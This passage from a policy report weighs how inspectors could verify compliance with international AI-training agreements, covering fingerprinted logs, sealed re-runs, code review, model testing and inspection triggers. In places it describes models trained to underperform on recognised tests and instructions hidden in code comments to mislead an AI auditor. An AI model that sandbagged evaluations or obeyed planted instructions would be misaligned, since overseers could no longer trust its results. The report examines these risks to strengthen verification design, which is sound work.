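A fingerprint also doesn't make a log true, since a host could falsify entries before sending the fingerprint. Baker suggests building a tamper-evident log into the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes recording outside the chips, with taps on every wire between the cluster and the outside world to fingerprint all the data going in and out. An auditor could later pick some of that traffic and require the host to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

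Power readings provide a cruder check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) starts with a verifier who knows only a chip's power use and the number format of its calculations. Knowing more, such as the chip's clock speed, would leave less room for hidden work.

Anyone who reads a laboratory's complete logs can learn about its projects, customers and failures. Inspectors can check the fingerprints and monthly totals routinely, but they should read individual entries only after a trigger, and only for the period the allegation covers.

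### Interviewing staff

Interviews are most useful when the allegation is that somebody falsified the records or omitted a run from them. Inspectors would choose names from a staff list, speak to each person alone, ask several people about the same events and compare their answers. But the host can coach its employees, frighten them or send the best-informed ones on holiday.

It is hard to limit what an interview exposes, because an engineer who explains why a job crashed may also reveal how the laboratory trains its models. The inspector also has to know enough to follow the answer. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate on an ordinary international budget would often send inspectors who know less than the engineers they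 question.

Short interviews with randomly chosen staff could be routine, partly because they make informants harder to identify. Inspectors should need grounds for suspicion before they question particular people about a particular run. Interview answers will rarely prove a violation, but they can help inspectors decide which log entries to check.

### Re-running part of a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on the model's errors on some of the data. Developers regularly save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. Anyone with a checkpoint, the data and the code can repeat the steps that followed and see whether they reach the next checkpoint. If they do, the log entry for those steps is probably genuine.

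*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to check one block of a run, meaning a few layers of the model over a few steps. The check takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that runs only approved software and hides its contents from the machine's owner.

1. The sealed machine loads the weights saved at the start of the block, along with the data the training software uses to plan its next adjustment.
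2. It calculates their fingerprints and compares them with those recorded during the original training. Any mismatch is a failure.
3. It recalculates the outputs of those layers and checks that they agree with the recorded outputs to within a set tolerance.
4. It recalculates the corrections and the new weights and checks those too.

Inspectors see only a pass or a fail. The check must tolerate small differences because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, according to the report on *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification held in May. This tolerance also lets a cheat hide small changes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) would remove it by recording details such as the software versions and the number of requests processed together, so that a second machine can reproduce the result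 exactly. That method covers inference, in which a finished model answers requests, but not yet training.

The main weakness of re-running is that it tests only recorded work. A host could use spare time and memory for training that it never logs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, argues that recomputing a model's outputs would hardly slow hidden training unless operators also proved how their chips and memory were being used and frequently wiped the memory so that no secret run could build up there.

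*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, combines several of these ideas in a design for existing data centres. Network taps lock the records in advance, auditors draw random samples, and several different kinds of machine repeat each calculation, so that a rigged machine would produce a different result from the others. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out a similar design and treats data centres unknown to the verifier as a separate, though very important, problem.

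Once both sides have machines they trust, a few random re-runs a month could be routine, because they expose little. Inspectors should need a trigger to request a larger sample from a chosen period.

### An undeclared run, settled without reading the weights

Suppose an agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a government alleges that a site with 20,000 chips carried one out in June. All the numbers here are illustrative. As in the earlier examples, each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The alleged run would have taken about 6.9 million of the 14.4 million chip-hours the site had available in 30 days.

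The inspectors first recount the chips and check the June logs against the fingerprints they already hold. The logs show 9 million chip-hours of work for customers and 3.8 million of training for a small, permitted model. The other 1.6 million are idle time, repairs and crashed jobs.

Even if all of that unexplained time went into the banned run, it would be too little. The host would have had to disguise another 5.3 million chip-hours as declared work, about 42% of the declared total. This makes random sampling very powerful. If inspectors choose ten declared chip-hours at random and re-run the segments of work that contain them, their chance of including at least one false entry is

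1 − (1 − 0.42)^10

or more than 99%. If a re-run exposed a false entry only half the time, 20 samples would give the same assurance. A host that trained more efficiently, at 60% of each chip's full speed, would need to disguise only about 24% of the declared work, and inspectors would need 18 samples.

The host must hand over the records before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose. The host's staff then load the checkpoints, data and code into the sealed machine, which reports a pass or a fail for each segment. The machine uses the model's weights, but the inspectors never see them.

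Inspectors should not treat one failed sample as proof of a violation. If 2% of an honest site's records are faulty, ten samples have an 18% chance of including at least one faulty record. A guilty host should fail about four of the ten, so inspectors who find only one failure can draw more samples.

A cheating host might split a banned run into several declared runs, each below the limit. Each would pass inspection because the declared work really took place. To catch this, inspectors would also compare the fingerprints at the start and end of each run. If one run begins with exactly the weights that another produced, the two should count as one. The host could change a few weights in between to break the match, so the agreement should require every run to start from either freshly generated random weights or a declared earlier model, with any changes to that model also on record.

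### Reviewing training code

Code review should be reserved for cases of suspicion. Code can show whether a developer used a banned training method or left out a promised safety measure, but it also contains some of the developer's most valuable ideas, and inspectors can't forget what they have read. Under managed access, one or two inspectors would read the relevant files at the developer's premises, on a computer with no network connection. They would take no copies and record only their answers to questions agreed beforehand.

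The host could show inspectors a harmless program instead of the one it used. To prevent this, its system should send the inspectorate a fingerprint of the code whenever a large run starts. Scher and Thiergart see a further use for temporary access to code. With correctly labelled examples of a site's work, inspectors might learn to recognise the same kinds of work later from outside measurements such as power use.

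An AI model could read the private files instead of a person. Rowstron (2026) tested this at ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Agentic Witnessing*. An AI auditor reads the files in a sealed environment, and the verifier sends it questions from outside. The auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks anything else, and the verifier never learns the reasons for an answer. The host records a fingerprint of every file before the session, and the audit stops if a file changes.

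Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, checking five properties of each, such as whether the code did what the paper described. The trial included deliberate mismatches between papers and code, and the auditor recognised them. This is promising for catching honest mistakes, but deliberate concealment would be much harder to detect, because a state hiding a banned method would write its code to mislead the auditor.

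A host could, for example, hide instructions to the auditor among the comments in its code. Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep such instructions out, because the auditor has to read the files. The system relies instead on a permanent record of what the auditor read. But the detailed record is encrypted so that only the host can open it, and in a dispute between states the host could refuse. An agreement would need to give part of the key to a neutral party, or treat a refusal to open the record as a breach.

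Because the small models that fit inside the sealed environment were less capable, the prototype also sent material to a commercial AI model outside it, which no government would accept for military code.

### How much yes-or-no answers reveal

With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits of information. Rowstron therefore puts a ceiling on what a verifier can learn in one session:

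leakage ≤ K × log₂(A)

where K is the number of questions and A the number of possible answers. Forty questions can reveal at most 80 bits. A model with two terabytes of weights contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could copy it this way.

The ceiling protects small secrets less well. A 256-bit encryption key is safe in one session, but four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits. An agreement would therefore have to limit the total number of questions over the years as well as the number in each inspection. The ceiling also limits only the quantity of information revealed, regardless of its value. A single "true" might confirm that a laboratory has made a new training method work, which could be worth more to a rival than thousands of lines of routine code. Both sides should therefore approve the list of questions, and a neutral official should settle disputes.

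The research on minimal disclosure that Daley cites measures how much information a check leaks beyond the answer itself, though so far only in six narrow tasks. It is useful evidence that designers can measure leakage instead of relying on an inspector's promise. But a real inspection would combine several checks, and each might leak a little.

Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to start testing such systems together before governments take firm positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty, though an AI group would have to work much faster.

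### Testing a model through an interface

If the allegation concerns what a model can do, inspectors can send it questions or tasks and compare the results with an agreed limit. For a model on public sale, this reveals only what customers can already see, so it can be routine. An unreleased model's abilities may be one of the laboratory's most important secrets, so testing them should require a trigger.

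However, the inspectors may not be testing the right model. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary customer access were generally not enough to confirm that the model in service was the one evaluated. A host could also put a filter in front of the model or train it to do badly on tests it recognises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that checks on public products would miss systems in private use, such as those for disinformation or cyberattacks.

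Scher and Thiergart would deal with substitution by running the model in a sealed environment and using the fingerprints that the host deposited earlier to check that the model's code and weights are the same in the test as in training or deployment. According to the report on *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that links each output to a particular set of weights.

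### Direct access to the weights

With the weights themselves, inspectors can do much more than ask questions. They can retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears, or examine its internal workings. A copy would also give them the finished product, so this measure should come last, when the others have failed to settle the allegation. In a managed version the weights would never leave the host's building:

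1. During training, long before any allegation, the host deposits fingerprints of the weights at agreed intervals.
2. After a trigger, both sides inspect a computer in a closed room on the host's premises and disconnect it from every network.
3. The host's staff load the weights, and the computer confirms that their fingerprint matches the deposited one.
4. The staff run the inspectors' tests while the inspectors watch. The screen shows only whether the model exceeded each agreed limit.
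5. Both sides watch the computer's memory being wiped, and the inspectors leave with a signed list of questions and answers.

The inspectors will want to keep the tests' contents secret, because otherwise the host could train future models to fail them. Harack and colleagues list transparent equipment with secret test content among their best practices. At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined described a way for auditors to test a model without getting access to it or revealing their tests to the developer. The host's staff could then start the tests without being able to read them.

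The computer is the weakest part of this plan. The report on *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that sealed environments require trust in the chip's manufacturer and typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also generally impractical for the largest models. Gloria Z (2026) also questions whether their security assumptions are acceptable in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. China might reasonably refuse to load its best model into a computer whose secret keys were created by an American company. Running each test on both an American and a Chinese machine would make results harder to falsify, but it would also give a spy a second machine to attack.

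### Seven measures in two tiers

| Measure | Allegation it can help settle | What it exposes | How a cheat could defeat it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recount chips | Declared chips are missing | Size and layout of the site | Borrow or fake chips | Routine |
| Audit job logs | Declared chips did an undeclared run | Projects, customers and timing | Write false logs from the start | Routine for fingerprints and totals, suspicion for entries |
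| Interview staff | Somebody falsified records | Whatever people let slip | Coach or frighten staff | Routine for random staff, suspicion for chosen people |
| Re-run samples | A job was not what the log says | A pass or a fail, if the seal holds | Do the work off the record | Routine for a few, suspicion for targeted samples |
| Review code | The developer used a banned method | Trade secrets | Show other code or mislead the reader | Suspicion |
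| Test through an interface | A model has a forbidden ability | What the model can do | Swap the model or make it underperform | Routine if released, suspicion if not |
| Access weights | A model has a hidden ability | Potentially the whole model | Hide an ability that the tests miss | Suspicion, as a last resort |

MIRI's draft treaty would let inspectors see some code and weights routinely, not only in cases of suspicion. But rival governments are more likely to sign an agreement that withholds code and weights until inspectors have a specific reason to look.

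The table also relies on technology that is not yet ready. Harack and colleagues estimate that it could be ready within a few years, even on the assumption that developers can spread training over many small sites and that militaries use AI for secret work. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more inspectors inside data centres than a later one. Until both sides have machines they trust, even a small re-run could expose code and data, so it should stay in the suspicion tier.

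### The chemical shielding list in a data centre

Some of the protective measures in the chemical treaty would work well at a data centre. Covering a rack's cables and labels hides its design but still lets inspectors count the chips. Random selection is more effective with job logs than with rooms, because inspectors can check many more log entries than rooms, and a large banned run would take up a large share of the entries. The treaty's rule that chemical analysis may show only whether a listed substance is present is a good model for checks with yes-or-no outputs. A rule that only one inspector may enter would suit code review.

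Logging off computers would leave inspectors with only rows of similar cabinets to examine. The host should be allowed to turn off displays unrelated to the allegation, but from the moment of notice it should have to keep the job records, checkpoints and logging system intact. The treaty's right to remove sensitive papers needs the same exception, because it would otherwise cover electronic logs.

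Monitoring vehicles at the exits would also miss the model weights, the most valuable thing on the site, if they were sent out over a network. Two terabytes of weights could be transferred in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The chemical treaty allows a host enough time to do this more than 50 times before it must start recording vehicles leaving the site.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring it closely. Limiting the speed of the outgoing connection would be one way to keep the weights in. At 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take nearly two days, while the site could still send a lot of text to customers. Network taps like those Cankaya and colleagues propose would also help, because inspectors could ask what was in an unusually large transfer. Both safeguards have to be in place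 before the host learns of an inspection. Neither would stop an engineer from sending a short description of a new training method.

### When only the model can settle the allegation

The case for keeping inspectors away from model weights is strongest when an agreement limits the size of training runs. A log can show how much computation a site did, but not whether the resulting model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid. If an agreement bans such abilities, someone eventually has to test the model.

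*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that treaties limiting capability most need a way for outsiders to verify claims about what a model can do, backed by an evaluation authority that all the parties share. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the underlying difference is that chemical weapons inspectors can ask whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous.

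*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof that lets a developer convince an auditor that a model achieves a certain result on a public dataset, without revealing anything else about the model. The developer first commits to a set of weights, and then can't switch to other weights or claim a false result.

This would give a developer excellent evidence that its model is good at something, but much weaker evidence that the model can't do something forbidden. A low score may be genuine and still misleading, because the developer may have trained the model to fail that test, or a different way of asking may bring out the ability. Training the model to fail is easier when the proof relies on public data, since the developer knows the questions.

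Even direct access may not settle the question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that traditional arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of AI models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive. Inspectors with full access could prove that a model has a forbidden ability by getting the model to use it. If they failed, the accuser could still say they hadn't tried hard enough.

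If negotiators ban certain AI abilities, they should expect to grant inspectors strictly managed access to model weights. They could largely avoid this by limiting the computation used in training runs, but would then have to lower the limit as developers learned to build more capable models with less.

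## What evidence should open an AI inspection, and who should decide

If inspectors may read a laboratory's log entries, code or weights only on suspicion, an agreement must define the grounds for suspicion and specify who judges them. Too low a standard would expose the secrets of many innocent sites, while too high a standard would let a violator finish a banned run before inspectors could look.

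### Five legal standards

Four of the texts discussed so far set a standard, and the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 adds a fifth.

| Text | Evidence required | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Nobody in advance, unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop the inspection |
| IAEA standard agreement | Information too inadequate for the agency to do its job | The agency's staff, then the Board if the state objects |
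| Test ban treaty | Data from monitoring stations or national technical means | The Council, with 30 votes in favour |
| EU AI Act | "Reason to suspect" for an alert, insufficient information for an evaluation | The expert panel for an alert, the AI Office for an evaluation |
| MIRI's drafts | "Credible information" | The Council, by majority or consensus |

None of these standards states how probable a violation must be, and they regulate different things. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* forbids unfounded requests, but it mainly requires the accuser to share what it has. The IAEA's standard concerns what inspectors don't know, so a state can meet it just by staying silent. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office a similar ground. The experts need little certainty to issue an alert under *Article 90*. "Credible"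 describes how far to trust the information, which may still prove very little, as when a credible engineer reports only that some chips arrived late.

The IAEA's standard is best suited to requests for job logs, because a host that controls its own records should gain nothing by withholding them. It is too low a threshold for access to code or weights, since any laboratory with poor paperwork would qualify for inspection.

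### The nuclear test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. No state has been able to request an on-site inspection under it. The treaty's rules are still useful because they specify which kinds of evidence may support an inspection request.

The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) requires an inspection request to be based on data from the International Monitoring System, "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. The monitoring system is a network of stations that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive material. It will have 337 facilities when complete. States must follow international law when gathering their own information.

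Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means because they expected the few states with the best satellites and sensors to use them selectively. The United States insisted on including these means, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis that sets out the American view of the treaty.

The word "technical" seems to rule out a request based only on the account of a spy or defector. An AI agreement with the same rule would waste much of what whistleblowers know about the purpose of a training run. The shared monitoring network is a better idea to copy, because it would let a government without satellites make a request and let any council member check the data.

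The treaty's Executive Council has 51 members, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so 22 members can stop one by abstaining. The 30-vote threshold settled a long dispute between supporters of red-light and green-light rules. The Council has 96 hours to decide, and during that time the accused state has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's request for an explanation. Some negotiators wanted the Council to wait for the result of these consultations, but others feared that short-lived traces of an explosion would disappear in the meantime. Running the deadlines in parallel also gives an innocent state a reason to answer quickly, since the Council may approve the inspection without hearing from it.

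The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the voting rule then reverses, so the inspection continues unless a majority of all members vote to stop it. Drilling for radioactive samples and extending the inspection from 60 days to as many as 130 each need separate approval by a majority. An AI agreement could separate its decisions in the same way, so that a council could approve access to logs without having to decide about weights at the same time.

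A recent dispute shows how hard the first vote could be. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and China called the accusation groundless (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), initially said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later it described two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said it could not tell from these data what had caused them. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of explosive power at which the network can identify a test. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake.

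If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have combined these signals with its own technical information and requested an inspection. Thirty governments would then have had to decide within four days whether such ambiguous evidence was enough, with no standard in the treaty for how much doubt to accept.

### Why most alarms would be false

The strength of an alarm as evidence depends on both the detector's accuracy and how rare violations are. Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites and 1% of them, or two, are violating it. An indicator such as a power reading catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average it will flag 1.6 guilty sites and 9.9 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is 1.6 out of 11.5, or about 14%.

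If inspectors act only when a second indicator, equally good and independent of the first, flags the same site, both will flag 1.28 guilty sites (2 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 0.5 innocent ones (198 × 0.05 × 0.05). The chance that a flagged site is guilty rises to 72%, but the share of violators caught falls to 64%.

For n independent indicators that all flag a site, the general rule is

odds of guilt = (1/99) × (0.80/0.05)^n

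The first fraction is the odds of guilt before any alarm, one guilty site for every 99 innocent ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 16. A third alarm would bring the chance of guilt to 98%.

The starting figure of 1% is a guess. If only one site in 1,000 were violating the agreement, two alarms would mean a 20% chance of guilt instead of 72%. States that distrust each other will start from different figures and may draw opposite conclusions from the same alarms.

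The two sides could at least agree on the error rates of verification methods. Daley proposes testing the methods against threat models both sides have accepted in advance, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel trusted by both sides could keep sensitive methods secret and release only the conclusions. This would make it harder for opponents of an agreement to invent a new technical doubt whenever negotiators came close to one, though the two sides would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

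### When two alarms are really one

The 72% figure holds only if the two indicators' errors are unrelated. In practice, one innocent event can set off both. A data centre that switches on newly delivered chips before updating its declaration will have more chips and use more power than the declaration accounts for.

Suppose the second indicator flags half of the innocent sites that the first wrongly flags, instead of 5% of them. About five innocent sites will then trigger both indicators, along with the 1.28 guilty ones, so a site that triggers both will have only a 21% chance of being guilty. Even if the second indicator repeats just 20% of the first's false alarms, the chance is 39%.

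People can also create the connection by reading one piece of evidence in light of another. In August 1997, American intelligence officials were watching activity at Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya when instruments recorded a seismic event in the region. According to a press report reproduced with the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), the agency told the White House that the event was probably an explosion at the site, and this warning led to a stiff complaint to Moscow.

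The event had taken place 130 kilometres from the test site, beneath the Kara Sea. The American government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The CIA said a panel of experts agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site that month, but found that the seismic event was almost certainly neither nuclear nor related to those experiments. Analysts had probably been more inclined to place the event at the site because they knew about the activity there.

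More sensitive instruments can make such mistakes more common. The introduction to *Anatomy of a False Alarm* (Sykes, 1997) warns that when networks can detect very small earthquakes near test sites, people will sometimes misidentify those earthquakes. An AI inspectorate that looked for ever smaller gaps in power or chip records would have the same problem.

An agreement should list in advance which pairs of indicators count as independent. A manufacturer's sales records and a failed re-run of a training job would be a good pair, because they come from different organisations and few innocent mistakes would affect both. Two readings from the same building's power system would not qualify. A different analyst should assess each indicator before learning about the other.

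### A graded trigger

The more a measure exposes, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Let p be the chance that a site is guilty, V the value of exposing a violation and H the harm that the measure does to an innocent site. If the measure would settle the matter, it is worth using when

p × V > (1 − p) × H

With one alarm, V must be at least 6.2 times H. With two independent alarms, V need be only 0.4 times H. This suggests three steps:

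| Evidence | Chance of guilt in the example | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| One anomaly | 14% | A query, which the host must answer by a deadline |
| Two independent anomalies | 72% | Log entries for the period in question |
| A conflict that the logs do not resolve, or a refusal | Up to 98% if the conflict is as informative as another independent alarm | Code review, then managed access to weights |

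A query does almost no harm to an innocent site, so it is justified even if only one alarm in seven is genuine. Reading log entries exposes much more, so a larger share of alarms should be genuine before inspectors do it. By the third step, inspectors have a specific contradiction to resolve, such as a log that does not match the fingerprint the host deposited earlier, and can limit their questions to it.

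The main advantage of this scheme is that a laboratory would know what inspectors could demand and when, and could often end the matter with a good answer to the first query. The test ban treaty requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods for much the same reason.

However, counting anomalies ignores how strong each one is. A recording of managers planning a banned run could be far better evidence than a strange power reading and a missing box of chips combined. The agreement should let a single piece of evidence open the logs if it is as informative as two ordinary anomalies, although this revives the dispute over who judges the evidence.

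A careful cheat could also avoid causing more than one anomaly at a time. In the example, 36% of violators would escape a double alarm without trying. Repeated checks would catch some of them later, but a method of concealment that works one month will often work the next.

H should include harm to the agreement as well as harm to the inspected laboratory. If each round of checks exposed the code of ten innocent sites, governments might leave the agreement, and then nobody would be checking any site. Those who think a single violation could be catastrophic will object that V is so large that one alarm should open everything, and the formula supports them if H covers only the harm to one laboratory. The harm to the agreement is a good reason to keep code and weights for the third step, but a weaker reason to protect logs. An agreement aimed at the gravest dangers could reasonably open logs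 after one alarm that the host had failed to explain.

The third step also has little force against a government that refuses every request. A state that will not show its logs is unlikely to hand over its weights, so at that point the agreement needs consequences for refusal rather than a right to further access.

### Who has inspected under past agreements

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) compares 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements, using an Uppsala University database of agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among more states, they did so under 53%, and international bodies handled the rest.

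International bodies ran 21% of all the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that provided for challenges. About 43% of the mechanisms run by these bodies provided for a challenge, compared with 5% of those in which states inspected each other. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspectorate's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries.

The pattern is striking, but the sample is small, and the figures describe what treaties provide for, including several provisions that have never been used. They don't show that international inspectors do the job better. They also don't show who should decide to open an inspection, because the body that carries it out may have no power to start it. The OPCW, for example, can carry out a challenge inspection but can't start one. For the near future, Chennery and colleagues would give priority to governments overseeing their own laboratories,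 while states prepare an international inspectorate.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same database, go further and want anomalies in computing records to open a challenge automatically, because they find that states tend not to request one when a powerful country protects the suspect. But a powerful protector could still shield a state that refused entry, as Russia and China can shield Iran in the Security Council. A cheating state that knew the exact threshold for a challenge could also try to stay just below it.

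### Three ways to decide, and the AI clock

A slow decision can make an inspection pointless. Suppose a site with 20,000 chips starts a banned run of 10^25 FLOP, which will take about 14.5 days at the speed assumed in earlier examples. An anomaly appears in the weekly report on day 7, and the host has 48 hours to explain it. Once someone approves an inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

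The table compares three ways of making that decision, using a hypothetical council of 51 in which 20 members support the inspection, 15 oppose it and 16 abstain.

| Who decides | Time to decide | Inspectors get in after | Result with this council |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secretariat | Same day | 10 days | Goes ahead |
| Council, red-light rule (39 votes to stop) | 12 hours | 10.5 days | Goes ahead |
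| Council, green-light rule (30 votes to approve) | 96 hours | 14 days if approved | Blocked |

Even with enough votes, the green-light rule would leave inspectors only about 11 hours before the run ended. The test ban treaty allows six days from request to arrival, so inspectors who took that long would arrive after the run had ended.

The green-light rule protects best against abuse, because an accuser has to persuade most of the council. A red-light rule lets through almost any request that a few members support. A secretariat is less likely than a rival government to invent a suspicion, but members may accuse it of bias. The test ban negotiators were wary enough to deny their secretariat any power to state conclusions about a country's compliance.

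Council votes hardly help in an agreement between only two powers. If the accused can vote, it can block every inspection under a green-light rule, which requires the council to approve each one. If it can't vote, the accuser decides alone. Such an agreement would need a joint secretariat or a neutral third party to judge the evidence.

Different steps should probably have different decision-makers. The secretariat should send queries and open logs on its own authority, using published criteria, because these steps are urgent and expose the least information. A larger council could have 12 hours to stop a code review under a red-light rule. Governments may insist on a green-light vote before inspectors get access to weights. The delay would matter less at that stage if somebody had already stopped the run and secured the evidence.

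That condition is essential because, under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could finish a banned run in 35 hours, before the answer to the query was due. Daley therefore also wants checks during training.

A query could also trigger a temporary hold on the site's logs, checkpoints and outgoing connection. About six in seven of the affected sites would be innocent, but the hold would reveal nothing about their work. After two independent anomalies, the secretariat could order a pause of the suspected job. An innocent developer could resume from its last checkpoint, losing time but little work, and the agreement could provide for compensation.

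### Refusals

A refusal is stronger evidence of guilt when innocent hosts rarely refuse. Suppose 60% of guilty hosts and 20% of innocent ones would refuse access to their logs. A refusal then triples the odds of guilt. After two independent alarms, a refusal would raise the chance of guilt from 72% to 89%. With no earlier alarm, the chance would rise only from 1% to 3%, so inspectors should not treat the refusal of a baseless request as strong evidence.

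Managed access makes refusals more informative, because an innocent host can protect its secrets without turning inspectors away. If only 5% of innocent hosts still refused, a refusal after two alarms would raise the chance of guilt to 97%. Fear of attack makes refusals less informative, because a state that expects an enemy to bomb any site it reveals may refuse whether it is guilty or not.

An agreement can treat refusing an inspection as a breach without claiming that the refusal proves a banned training run. The IAEA's Board treated North Korea's refusal this way. The penalty for refusing should be at least as heavy as the penalty for the suspected violation. Otherwise a guilty host would do better to keep inspectors out.

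Partial refusals are harder to classify. Inspectors under both the test ban treaty and the chemical treaty must report how far the host cooperated, and they may attach differing observations. An AI inspectorate should do the same, so that governments can tell a host that covered one screen from one that offered nothing.

### Quotas and penalties for abuse

MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year in one country looks reasonable or far too low, depending on what triggers an inspection. If all 200 sites were in one country and inspectors checked them monthly, inspecting after a single anomaly would produce about 119 false alarms a year. Requiring two independent anomalies would reduce that to about six, well within the limit. If the second indicator repeated half of the first one's mistakes, there would be 59, again above the limit.

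A better quota would count only inspections that found nothing. Accusers would have a reason to save their requests for strong cases, and a violator could not rely on successful inspections to use up the quota. The test ban treaty has no yearly limit on inspections, but a state does not have to accept two at once, so one long inspection could keep inspectors away from a second site for months.

Penalties should punish dishonest requests but not honest mistakes. If two alarms mean a 72% chance of guilt, even well-founded requests will lead to innocent sites 28% of the time, and a government that had to pay for each mistake might stop requesting inspections. The test ban treaty's penalties are suitably narrow, since they apply only if the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason. The Council can then make the accuser pay for the preparations.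 It can also impose a penalty that would worry a rich government more, which is to suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

Bad faith is difficult to prove in one case, but a record of requests can reveal it. Suppose an honest accuser requests inspections only where there is a 72% chance of a violation, and inspectors find proof at half of the sites in violation. Each request then has a 64% chance of finding nothing. Five empty inspections in a row would happen about 11% of the time, too often to justify punishing the accuser. Ten in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so the council could reasonably demand to see the evidence behind the next request before letting it proceed.
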